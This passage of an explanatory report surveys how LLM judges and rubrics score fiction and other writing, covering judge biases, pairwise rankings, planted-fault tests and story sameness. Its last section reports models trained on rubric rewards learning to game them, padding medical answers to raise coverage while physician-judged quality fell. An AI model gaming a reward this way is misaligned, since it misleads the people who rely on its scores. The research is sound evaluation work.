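| Essays by learners of English | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Summaries | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Descriptions of structured data | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

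The comparison is a little unfair, because only RULERS was adjusted using 200 human scores. Hong and colleagues gave the simplest method the same adjustment, this time with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On the students' essays, its agreement rose from 0.46 to 0.54, still far below the 0.71 that RULERS reached with that judge. On summaries, the adjusted simple method got 0.37 and RULERS got 0.40, which is well within the margin of error. So the checklist and the evidence seem to matter a lot for essays and perhaps hardly at all for summaries. With the two Llama judges, another checklist method did better than RULERS on summaries.

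None of these texts is fiction, and fiction would be a harder case. The final stage needs reliable human scores to match, and scores from one reader for each of 200 stories would be unreliable because readers disagree so much about literary quality. The adjustment would also need redoing as models improve, since it has no human scores to go by for stories better than any of the original 200. RULERS also uses the rubric as written, so if L1 doesn't say what "earned" means, the model will pick a meaning and apply it to every story.

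### What a judge made of 200 stories

Tutone and colleagues compared a judge with human readers on real fiction. They took 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts, and had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 stories each from other prompts on the same forum. In all, 115 readers gave 441 ratings without knowing who had written what. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the same stories on the same 11 qualities, from 1 to 5. Here are five of them:

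| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The readers' scores for the two sets differed significantly on only two qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and the AI stories scored higher on both. The judge scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities. It gave all 100 AI stories a perfect 5 on six of them, including originality and overall creativity.

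Tutone and colleagues call this a strong bias towards AI writing. That description is fairer for novelty, where the judge's gap was nearly five times the readers', than for elaboration, where the readers' gap was larger. A more basic problem is that the judge's scores were far too high for all the stories. The Reddit stories averaged 4.90 out of 5 for creativity, which leaves almost no room to rank them or to score a better story higher.

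The judge was also bad at ranking the human stories against one another. Its scores had a rank correlation with the readers' of 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Noise in the readers' ratings must explain some of this, because each story had only about two ratings. If single readers were as unreliable here as those who rated psychological depth in the previous section (a reliability of 0.24), the average of two ratings would have a reliability of about 0.39, and even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with that average at only about 0.62.

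There are other reasons for caution. Llama 3.3 was already an old model, and the researchers tested no other judge. About 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers and could choose to read the stories in Italian. Readers who chose Italian read the human stories in a translation by Gemini 3 Pro, which may have made the two sets of stories seem more alike than they were.

Another result suggests that judges are least reliable when comparing human writing with model writing. *StoryAlign* (2026), a study of models trained to score stories, checked a widely used scoring method against human preferences. The method picked the preferred story 94% of the time when both were by models, but only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, when one was by a person. Such a judge could rank models quite well and still be useless for deciding whether any of them writes as well as a person.

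### Testing the judges themselves

The usual way to test a judge is to count how often it picks the text that people preferred. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit. The best judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the human preference 73% of the time. Two kinds of model trained on another 43,827 pairs both reached 78%.

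Whether 73% is good enough depends on the kind of errors. Suppose readers prefer model X's stories to model Y's 60% of the time, and the judge's errors are random. The judge will then prefer X's stories in

(0.60 × 0.73) + (0.40 × 0.27) ≈ 55%

of pairs. The gap between the models shrinks, but X still comes out ahead, and with enough pairs the builder will see it. If the errors come from a liking for Y's style, though, the judge may put Y ahead, and more pairs will only make the wrong answer look more certain. LitBench's overall percentage can't show which kind of error a judge makes.

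*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) combined five sets of comparisons, 4,729 in all, into a more varied test called the Writing Quality Benchmark. All three researchers had worked on the Torrance test for fiction. Some pairs compare two AI texts, some compare an award-winning author with a student imitating that author, and some compare human writing with AI writing. Experts judged four of the sets, and members of the public judged the fifth. The Synthetic Mirror set consists entirely of human texts paired with AI ones, so the table shows it separately.

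| Judge | All five sets | Synthetic Mirror | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.9% | 7.5% | 49.3% |
| o1 | 51.7% | 25.8% | 58.2% |
| o3 | 64.3% | 67.7% | 63.5% |
| Pangram, an AI detector | 65.0% | 100% | 56.2% |
| Small model trained on experts' edits | 74.3% | 99.8% | 67.9% |

GPT-4o did worse than guessing overall because in Synthetic Mirror it nearly always chose the AI text. In the paper's example, a language model preferred its own paragraph about a restaurant dinner to one by Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux, giving sensible-sounding reasons such as smoother flow and greater emotional depth.

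The trained model learned from 1,000 AI-written paragraphs that experts had then improved. It beat o3 by ten points overall but by only about four without Synthetic Mirror. Pangram's score explains the smaller lead, because Pangram matched o3 overall just by recognizing machine text, without measuring quality. The trained model may also rely partly on recognizing machine text, although it was clearly better than o3 at choosing between AI drafts and edited versions of them (73% against 41%).

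The gap between the trained model's scores for two versions of a passage gives some indication of how reliable its choice is. Nine professional writers ranked different versions of the same passages. When the model's scores for two versions were within half a point of each other on its ten-point scale, a writer agreed with its choice only 55% of the time. When the scores were more than three points apart, agreement rose to 80%. A builder could use the score gap to decide which pairs to send to people.

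### When every verdict favors the model

These judges are old now, and o3 was already much better than GPT-4o. But newer judges still prefer machine prose. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a paper from Meta, took good computer-science papers, removed one section from each, such as the introduction, and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges.

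When asked which version was better, the judge chose the model's between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time, depending on the writer and the judge. The researchers then had GPT-5.6 use the rest of the paper to write a rubric for each missing section. With these rubrics, the model's version scored higher every time.

The rubrics went wrong by listing the claims, methods and results that the section ought to mention, which rewarded a summary of the whole paper. The human authors lost points for things they had left out on purpose. The same thing could easily happen with fiction. If a rubric for the smog letters listed the buses, the cinema, the coughing and the dead, a letter that mentioned them all would score higher than one in which a widow avoids mentioning something.

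The researchers repaired the rubrics by repeatedly rewriting the instructions for generating them. After each round, another model processed the cases where the human section had scored too low and proposed a revision. The revision had to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". On papers held back for checking, the average score for model-written sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the average for human-written sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0. The improved rubrics rewarded concise writing that kept to the section's purpose.

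All this assumes that the human sections were better, and the researchers didn't ask independent readers to confirm it. Rewriting a rubric until the human sections score higher will tend to produce that result whether or not they are better. The best evidence that the rubric measures more than human authorship is that the human lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for well-written papers but only 0.37 for badly written ones. A rubric that only detected human writing should have favored both about equally.

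The repair also needs a capable judge. The researchers developed similar rubrics for continuing stories by authors such as Pulitzer and Nobel winners, then tested them with several judges. Only the weakest judge, Qwen3.5-27B, still scored the model's continuations higher than the authors' own, by an average of 0.55 points.

### When judges agree with each other

*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why agreement between two model judges is weak evidence that either can be trusted. In the study, 105 researchers compared reviews of the scientific literature on topics they knew, some written by people and some by AI systems. When a human review was matched against an AI one and there was a clear winner, the AI review won only 23% of the time. Two model judges, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, then judged a sample of the same pairs.

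| Who agreed with whom | Overall usefulness | Support for claims |
|---|---|---|
| One expert with another | 86% | 56% |
| One judge with the other | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen3-235B with the experts | 61% | 55% |

The judges agreed with each other much more than Qwen agreed with the experts. If the two judges had each matched the experts 61% of the time and made unrelated errors, they would have agreed with each other only

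0.61² + 0.39² ≈ 52%

of the time. The actual figure was 75%, so they must share many of their errors. Zhao and colleagues suspect a common liking for fluent, well-formatted text. The comparison isn't exact, because the experts could call a tie or reject both drafts, and the judge then got half a point whatever it said, which pulls its score towards 50%. Even so, the ranking based on Qwen's choices put the human drafts eighth out of ten, whereas the experts had put them first.

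A panel of judges from several companies may therefore be less varied than it looks. Before relying on the panel, a builder should measure how often each judge agrees with good human readers, not just with the other judges.

Zhao and colleagues showed Qwen examples of past expert comparisons with a similar topic or structure, along with research gaps that human authors had pointed out. The correlation between its ranking of the systems and the experts' ranking rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Matched examples did better than the same number chosen at random, which may be why examples helped less on the Writing Quality Benchmark, where five of them raised GPT-4o only from 41% to 54%.

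### From choices to a ranking

In many of these tests, the judge picked the better of two texts instead of scoring each one. Side-by-side comparison is attractive when a judge gives nearly every story a 5, because the judge has to choose. It also removes the effect of differences in severity, since a harsh grader and a lenient one may give Story B a 5 and an 8 but still agree that it is better than Story A.

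To turn a pile of choices into a ranking, researchers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each story or writer a single rating. On the scale familiar from chess, the ratings predict who will win:

chance that X beats Y = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Y's rating − X's rating) ÷ 400))

Software finds the ratings that best fit all the results. Suppose readers prefer Story B to Story A 70% of the time, a gap of 147 points, and Story C to Story B 60% of the time, a gap of 70. C should then be 217 points above A and beat it about 78% of the time, even if nobody has compared those two directly. This means a hundred stories can be rated by comparing only a fraction of their 4,950 possible pairs.

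On overall usefulness, the experts in LitReview Arena rated human drafts 220 points above GPT-5.2's, which means a human draft should win about 78% of the time. But ratings based on Qwen's choices put human drafts 2,180 points below GPT-5.2's, which means a human draft should practically never win.

The formula assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. If readers who love dry humor prefer B to C, and others prefer C to A and A to B, no set of ratings can fit all three preferences, and the software will return a compromise that matches nobody's taste.

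Education researchers call side-by-side comparison "comparative judgment". In *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*, Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024) compared it with scoring each text against a few sample texts of known quality. The two sets of scores agreed closely and seemed to measure the same thing, but raters who used sample texts tended to bunch their scores in the middle. So side-by-side comparison may spread the texts out more, but it doesn't necessarily uncover a different kind of quality.

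Fiction benchmarks have also been moving toward side-by-side comparison. On EQ-Bench's creative-writing leaderboard, a judge first scores each model's stories with a rubric to estimate the model's position, and comparisons with models of similar strength then settle its rank. Close matches are the most informative because the results of the others are predictable. Lech Mazur's story benchmark switched from rubric scores to comparisons in April 2026. Hemingway-bench uses a panel of writers instead of a model judge. The company that runs it sells human evaluation, so it has an interest in showing that human judges are worth paying for, but its case is reasonable given the evidence on model judges.

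### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison has no pass mark. Story C can beat Story B, and Story B can beat Story A, whether all three are brilliant or all three are unprintable. Adding the same number to every rating calculated from the comparisons changes none of the predicted results, so no particular rating means "good enough". LitReview Arena partly solves this by letting its experts vote "Both Bad". Another solution is to choose one story that is only just worth printing, compare every other story with it, and pass those that usually win.

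A side-by-side comparison also doesn't tell the writer what to fix. A writer who hears that the typist's letter lost to the bus conductor's won't know whether to work on the voice, the clichés or the ending. The experts in LitReview Arena voted on four separate qualities as well as overall usefulness, which helps in principle. But the systems' ratings for structure had a rank correlation of 0.99 with their ratings for overall usefulness, so those separate votes added little to the ranking.

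Side-by-side comparisons can also be biased, because some judges favor whichever text comes first, or whichever comes second. The standard remedy is to judge every pair in both orders. *EnGRICH* (2026), a method for training judges on human critiques, did this with LitBench, turning 2,480 pairs into 4,960 verdicts. A judge that always picked the first story would then be right exactly half the time, no better than chance. If a judge picks a different story when the order is swapped, the builder can count the pair as a tie.

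Length needs controlling too. When Meta's researchers set no length, models wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals, which tended to raise their scores. With human readers, first impressions are probably a bigger worry. A reader who has to compare 50 pairs in an afternoon may choose after a paragraph or two, before reaching the last line that Story B depends on.

A reader asked which story is better also has no particular reason to look anything up, so Story C might beat Story B repeatedly without anybody noticing the coronation. For the smog brief, it makes sense to keep the checklist for format and history, where a grader can point to the fault, and to use comparisons for the literary criteria. Readers would then compare the corrected letters.

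## Testing whether a rubric catches the failures that matter

Careful graders can agree about a story and all miss the sentence that ruins it. The most direct way to check for this is to insert such a sentence and see whether the score changes. The rubric builder first has to know which failures are worth testing for.

### What readers complain about

In *Fabula*, Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026) asked 25 writers to try a storytelling tool from Google DeepMind. Several praised how it built scenes, but others called its writing "generic", "corny" and "creative 101", and one said it had no grasp of irony. The paper also lists complaints from earlier research, including clichés, a lack of subtext, and predictable endings with a moral.

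In *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds*, Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues (2026) gave four models the first sentences of old books and classified each sentence of the resulting stories by how it treated the setting. Sentences that mainly create atmosphere, such as one about a smell "reminiscent of dust and distant rain", made up about 47% of GPT 4.1's English openings and 19% of the human ones. The English books date from 1800 to 1920, so changing fashions may explain part of the gap, and atmosphere isn't always empty. But readers may well wonder what so much of it is for.

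Plots repeat too. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) describes 11,800 stories that GPT-4o-mini wrote about 236 countries. Whatever the country, the main character usually lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) found that when popular Chinese models continued a novel, they kept writing about a hero who sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs.

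The table shows where a grader could see each failure, and which smog criterion covers it.

| Failure | Visible in | Smog criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Broken continuity | A single criterion | L4 |
| Cliché | A single criterion | L3 |
| Unearned ending | A single criterion | L1 |
| Moral in the last paragraph | A single criterion | None |
| Ornament without meaning | The whole story | None |
| Generic voice, no subtext | The whole story | L2, in part |
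| Stock names and plots | Many stories | None |
| Sameness across stories | Many stories | None |

A stated moral is easy to test for with the criterion "The last paragraph does not state what the writer has learned", which Story A fails. L1 doesn't cover this fault, because a story can prepare carefully for a moral. Ornament is harder to test for, since a grader can't tell whether the smell of rain matters until the story is over. A grader who reads only one smog letter can't catch a stock name, because a widow called Margaret is a fault only if other letters use her too.

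### How to plant a fault

The test compares each story with a damaged copy of itself:

1. Collect about 40 stories that careful readers consider free of the fault.
2. Copy each one and insert a single fault, changing as little else as possible. Write down the faulty passage and the criterion that should fail.
3. Make a harmless change of similar size to the clean version, so that graders can't identify the faulty copy by its patched prose.
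4. Shuffle the 80 texts and have graders mark them without knowing which are faulty. No grader should see both versions of a story.
5. For each pair, record whether the right criterion changed from pass to fail, whether the grader quoted the planted passage, which other verdicts changed, and how far the total moved.

The quotation matters because a grader can fail a story on the right criterion for the wrong reason. The same procedure works for a wrong date or a closing moral, but less well for dullness, because changing one sentence rarely makes a good story dull.

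Suppose a builder runs this test on L4, which requires events and physical positions to stay consistent, and the grader fails 14 of the 40 faulty copies (35%) and 4 of the 40 clean ones (10%). If the same four stories failed in both versions, the planted fault changed the verdict for only ten of the 40 stories.

What these rates mean in practice depends on how common the fault is. If 20% of the stories in use have it, 100 stories would divide like this:

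| | Fail L4 | Pass L4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Sound | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

So 65% of the faulty stories pass, and only 7 of the 15 flagged stories (47%) are faulty. A pass is weak evidence too, because it lowers the chance that a story is faulty only from 20% to 15%. As models improve and the fault becomes rarer, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms. If only 2% of stories had the fault, about one flag in 15 would be correct.

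Forty pairs also leave a lot of uncertainty. With 14 out of 40, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 50%.

Even when the grader notices the fault, the total hardly moves. Suppose the builder adds a sentence to Story C in which the widow's son, to whom she is writing abroad, comes in and sits down opposite her. The letter now makes no sense. But with ten equal criteria, failing L4 lowers its score by only 0.10, from 0.90 to 0.80, and it still beats Stories A and B. Across all 40 pairs, the average drop in the total from this criterion is

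(0.35 − 0.10) × 0.10 = 0.025

Weights of 5, 3 and 1 help a little: Story C would fall from 0.84 to 0.69, still just above Story A's 0.66. Making L4 a gate would give the ruined letter a zero if the grader noticed the fault, but with these error rates it would also give a zero to one sound story in ten. The builder should improve the detection rate before making the penalty harsher.

### Plot holes in old stories

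In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) ran a test much like this one on fairy tales, myths and other old stories. A language model divided each story into three acts and picked a fact from the first act that was moderately important to the plot. Another model rewrote the whole story as if that fact were false. The researchers then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. For example, if the first act said that a prince had no brothers, the later acts might include one.

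This doesn't always produce a contradiction, so at least three people checked each result, and about 70% passed. The final set had 207 faulty stories and 207 untouched originals, averaging 731 words. A second set had 200 longer stories, averaging 2,703 words. The table shows how often each grader correctly judged whether a story had a plot hole.

| Grader | Short stories | Longer stories |
|---|---|---|
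| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% |
| o1, medium reasoning effort | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 64% | 56% |
| Nine English undergraduates | 76% | Not tested |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

The students judged a sample of 50 short stories. They mostly went wrong by overlooking details, while the models also reported plot holes that weren't there. The models took a character's bluff for a contradiction, for instance, or objected to magic in a fairy tale.

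In a stricter version, graders also had to point to the contradiction in the text. The best model and the students both scored 68%, compared with 50% for always answering "no error". On the longer stories, the best score was 53%, barely above the 51% for always answering "no error".

One weakness of the design is that a model had rewritten parts of every faulty story and none of the originals, so a grader might have noticed the rewriting instead of the plot hole. Requiring the grader to point to the contradiction reduces this problem. The models are also old, and newer ones may do much better.

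Ahuja and colleagues' best detector was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second step to check its findings. It classified 74% of the short stories correctly and reported a plot hole in 14% of the originals. Half the stories were faulty, so it must have caught about 62% of the planted holes. The researchers then ran it on modern retellings of the same stories by other models, and it reported plot holes in 27% of those by Claude 3.5 Haiku and 53% of those by GPT-4o-mini. In some retellings, a horse talked to its owner in a modern setting and no character was surprised.

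A builder can use the results of a planted-fault test to correct such figures:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For GPT-4o-mini, this gives (0.53 − 0.14) ÷ (0.62 − 0.14), or about 81%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it gives about 27%. These are rough estimates, because the detector may not be equally accurate on modern retellings, and accidental plot holes may be easier or harder to spot than planted ones.

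### Newer tests and longer stories

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors, then gave the stories to a checker based on OpenAI's o4-mini. The checker found 55% of the errors, and 88% of its reports were correct. It found 62.5% of the factual errors but only 35% of those in tone, style or point of view.

Two professional novelists found far fewer errors (17.1% in the paper's text, 13.9% in its table). But they read all 200 stories within two days, for a dollar a story, so the result is weak evidence of what careful readers would find. The paper also doesn't describe any error-free copies, so we can't tell how often the checker would find fault with a sound story. The checker might also find much less than 88% of the errors in stories with fewer than five each.

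*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) adapted this benchmark for stories of up to 100,000 words. Wan and Chen reported 5.4 errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5.6 Luna, while Li and colleagues had reported 0.11 for the older GPT-5 at a similar story length. The newer model is very unlikely to be nearly 50 times worse, so most of the difference probably comes from the judge and its instructions. A builder who knew each judge's detection and false-alarm rates could correct the two figures and compare them.

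A judge that reads an entire novel can't list every contradiction in it. In one trial, reported errors per 10,000 words fell by roughly 40% as length increased from 20,000 to 50,000 words, and by about as much again from 50,000 to 100,000, even though the writing had not improved. Wan and Chen therefore have the judge read everything but report only contradictions that appear in the last 10,000 words or so. A short story doesn't need this, but a rubric builder should still plant faults in stories of the length that the rubric will grade.

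The criterion's wording may also help. In *When Stories Evolve* (2026), a judge that reports a contradiction must name the earlier fact and the conflicting claim, explain why both can't be true, and show that nothing in between accounts for the change. The majority verdict of three judges matched human labels 85.7% of the time on 120 simulated stories. L4 could use the same four requirements. A grader would then have to check whether the widow's son had come home before reporting that he was in two places.

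### Sameness across stories

In a very short Kafka story, a lost man asks a policeman the way, and the policeman tells him to give it up. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the beginning of the story and asked for 100 continuations. In 50 of them, the policeman tells the man to take the second left. In another 18 he tells him to take the second right, and 16 mention a bakery.

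Any one of these continuations could pass a reasonable checklist. A rubric scores each text on its own, so a model that wrote the same good story a hundred times would average as high as if it had written a hundred different good stories. A criterion for originality doesn't solve this, because a grader who sees one story at a time can't know what the model wrote the other 99 times.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, similarly complains in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* that benchmarks that score each sample in isolation do nothing to discourage mode collapse, a model's tendency to keep producing the same few outputs. Branwen proposes several automatic tests but reports no results for them. In one, a model expands a summary into a story, summarizes the story, expands that summary, and so on until it repeats itself. The sooner it repeats itself, the lower it scores.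 In another, meant to catch tidy morals, one model writes a story that is supposed to have no point, and other models identify the point. If they all give the same answer, the story does have a moral.

The simplest measure for a set of stories is the chance that two of them, picked at random, make the same choice. For the policeman's directions, it is at least

0.50² + 0.18² ≈ 28%

A builder could generate 50 smog letters and calculate this for the writer's name, the writer's job and the letter's ending. The builder would then need to compare the result with letters that 50 people wrote to the same brief, because the brief itself makes the letters alike.

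Xu and colleagues measure repetition in the plot more precisely. They cut a story into short segments and have a model write 20 continuations from each earlier point in the story. Another model call checks whether each continuation contains something like the later segment. If a proportion *p* of them do, the segment scores −log *p*, so a plot turn that appears in half the continuations gets 0.7, and one that appears in only one of the 20 gets 3.0. The final score is an average over all the earlier points, with more weight on those near the beginning, because a turn that a model can already guess there is especially predictable.

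Human stories scored significantly higher than those by GPT-4 and Llama 3. The scores also correlated at 0.55 with how surprising four readers found each segment, which was better than any one reader's correlation with the other three. But scoring a 500-word story takes 910 model calls, which cost about $7 at 2025 prices.

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, used a method that needed fewer resources and tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took a reference story and two others written to the same prompt, and asked which of the two had a narrative more similar to the reference. Two people agreed on the answer 86% of the time, and an automatic method agreed with people 82% of the time.

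When one of the two stories came from the same model as the reference, the automatic method usually chose it. The rate was between 80% and 90% for nearly all the larger models and 73.9% for Kimi K2.5. When the reference and one of the two stories were both by people, the method chose the human story only 30.8% of the time, which means a person's story usually had more in common with a model's story than with another person's.

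Stories by different models also resembled each other. When the reference story was by a model and one of the others was by a person, the method chose the human story only 9% to 17% of the time. This helps answer the objection that the comparison may seem unfair because each model is a single writer, whose stories might resemble each other as one person's might, whereas the human stories came from many people on Reddit.

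The usual remedies did little. Showing models all the earlier stories and asking for one as different as possible reduced the repetition somewhat, but their stories were still much closer to each other than to human ones. Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's word choices more random, clearly helped only one of the three models tested, an early version not yet trained on people's preferences.

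A builder should therefore report sameness across stories separately from the rubric scores. Deducting points from individual stories would be arbitrary, because the first story to use "second left" is no different in this respect from the fiftieth.

### Known rankings and strongest objections

A rubric that catches planted faults may still rank stories badly, so the builder should also test it on pairs of stories where good readers already agree which is better. *RAVEL* (2026) ran this kind of test on general writing, using texts that trained people had scored from 1 to 5. Its model judge put 88% to 92% of pairs in the right order with a rubric, and 72% to 78% without one. Giving the judge a high-quality reference text for comparison helped even more, by 36 points on one task.

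The pairs should resemble the judgments the rubric will be used to make. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, reports that model ratings agree closely with human ones when ranking whole writing systems but only weakly or moderately on individual stories. Some pairs should also compare a tidy, dull story with a better but messier one, as Stories A and B do. The smog checklist would fail that test with equal weights because it gives both stories the same score.

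The last check compares the rubric with readers' own objections. Before seeing the rubric, each reader writes down their strongest objection to each story. Someone else then matches each objection to a criterion, or to none. Suppose that of 40 objections, 18 match a criterion the story failed, 10 match a criterion it passed, and 12 match none. The rubric has caught 18 of the 40 objections, or 45%. The 12 unmatched objections suggest new criteria, while the 10 that match a criterion the story passed suggest a problem with the wording or the grading.

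Sometimes a criterion rewards the very thing readers object to. Mirowski and colleagues built an automatic grader with 63 guidelines drawn largely from books on storytelling, and an improved version correlated at 0.83 with people's preferences between screenplays. Yet one guideline rewards settling most of the audience's uncertainty by the end, which could favor the tidy endings that writers complain about. Another rewards describing the setting in sensory detail, which GPT 4.1 already does too much. The researchers also acknowledge that a grader designed to reduce inconsistencies might filter out the absurd or unexpected moments that experienced writers want, and one writer they interviewed asked for an "absurdity dial".

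## What happens when models are trained to score well on a rubric

A criterion that rewards tidy endings does limited harm if it is only used to grade finished stories. But if a model is also trained on the scores, it will write more and more tidy endings because they earn points.

### From rubric to reward

Reinforcement learning with a rubric repeats these steps hundreds of times:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often eight.
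2. A model judge checks each answer against the criteria.
3. A program combines the verdicts into one number, the reward, usually with a weighted sum.
4. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, then makes the model more likely to produce the above-average answers and less likely to produce the others.

The last step does not depend on why an answer scored well. With ten equally weighted criteria, meeting any one of them adds 0.1 to the reward, however hard it is. Suppose 60% of a model's smog letters contain two period details and 10% have an earned ending. Putting the details in every letter would raise the average reward by 0.04, and so would raising the share of earned endings to 50%. The model will probably learn to include the details first, because that takes only a habit of mentioning stopped buses, while writing earned endings requires planning whole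 letters.

### A medical model that scored higher and got worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how much damage training on a rubric can do. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with about 30 criteria each, using a weighted sum as the reward, then scored it in two ways on HealthBench, a set of health conversations. The coverage score used detailed checklists for each question, like those used in training. The other score used criteria, left out of training, that physicians had written to judge whether an answer got the decision right for that user.

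Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The grader was a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it matched physicians' verdicts almost as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65).

After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the reply ran to nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that advice to seek emergency care should not be buried in other text. But length alone didn't explain the fall in the physicians' score. When the researchers halved the maximum length during training, answers became 42% shorter and the score was still only 27.1.

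### Testing the reward with small edits

The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how much each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100. The last two columns show alternatives to the weighted sum, both of which the next part explains.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | Groups with vetoes |
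|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase, keeping the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer could drop its most important advice and still score higher by naming one extra item. A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about a point, so differences of that size mean little.

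This test would be easy to adapt for fiction. The rubric's builder could take each smog letter and, in one copy, add a sentence that lists the buses, the cinema and the coughing, then in another copy delete the passage that prepares for the ending. If the list raises the reward and the deletion barely lowers it, a model trained on the rubric will learn to write lists.

### Criteria that must hold together

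The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and pays for a group only if everything in it holds:

reward = total weight of the groups in which every criterion holds ÷ total weight of all groups

A group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights. If the criteria are independent, the extra reward for meeting one of them more often is

group's share of the total weight × chance that all its other criteria hold

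In the smog checklist, the four literary criteria would together have a share of 0.4. If each of the other three held half the time, the earned ending would add 0.4 × 0.5³ = 0.05 on average, half of the 0.1 it adds in the plain sum. If each held 90% of the time, it would add 0.4 × 0.9³ = 0.29, nearly three times as much as in the plain sum. The reward therefore increases most when the model fixes the last fault in a nearly good story.

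Grouping the medical criteria without rewording them raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 34.9, which recovered about a third of the loss. The full method also rewrites each group as a paragraph and adds a veto, a condition that fails the group whatever else the answer contains. It reached 36.8, with coverage of 35.0.

That is still far below the untrained model's 54.1, partly because the method still adds the groups' scores together. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it turned 32 criteria into four groups. The group about recognizing an emergency carried 59 of the 233 points, so an answer could miss the emergency and still earn 75% of the reward.

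Badly chosen groups could also make a fiction rubric worse. If the ten criteria have equal weight and are grouped into format, history and literary quality, Story A gets 0.6, Story B gets 0.4 and Story C gets 0.7. Story B scores lower than Story A, the dull letter, because it loses all its format and history points over small faults.

### Why did writing improve?

The same researchers also trained models on writing tasks and got very different results. The table shows scores out of 100 for the 4-billion-parameter model. Creative-v3 is the rubric part of EQ-Bench's creative-writing test.

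| Training | WritingBench | Creative-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 27.9 |
| Weighted sum | 64.6 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric | 67.1 | 37.7 |

Two judge models also compared the untrained model with the one trained on the weighted sum, without seeing a rubric. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model. In writing, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in none of 300 pairs and GPT-5.6 Luna preferred it in four, with a few ties.

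Writing rubrics may be harder to exploit, since naming an item without developing it earned only 1.3 points in writing, which could be chance. The lack of a reward for naming can't be the whole explanation, because science answers became less focused and less suited to the person asking even though naming earned nothing there either. Unrequested material also earned 18.9 points in writing. Perhaps such material does less harm in a story than in advice about a feverish baby, or the trained model works it into the story better. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests the second possibility but leaves the question open.

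The other explanation is that the judges miss the same flaws as the rubric. If both reward atmosphere, a model that overuses it will score well with both. No human readers compared these texts, and the evidence from literature reviews showed that two model judges can agree with each other far more than one of them agrees with experts. However, these judges did detect the damage in medicine, and a general preference for AI text can't explain a choice between two AI texts.

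Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) also showed, in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, that fiction rubrics can be exploited. They trained the same small model to write stories, with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. Under a fixed rubric, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but a stronger judge showed no steady increase in how often it preferred the trained model's stories. The stories repeated more phrases, and one contained a string of stray symbols mid-sentence. The frozen copy was a much weaker judge than most, which probably made it easier to exploit.

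Rubric training probably did improve the writing of a weak model, but by less than the near-unanimous verdicts suggest. The human evaluations in the next three studies support the claim that the writing improved. None of these results shows what would happen to a model that already writes well.

### One criterion at a time

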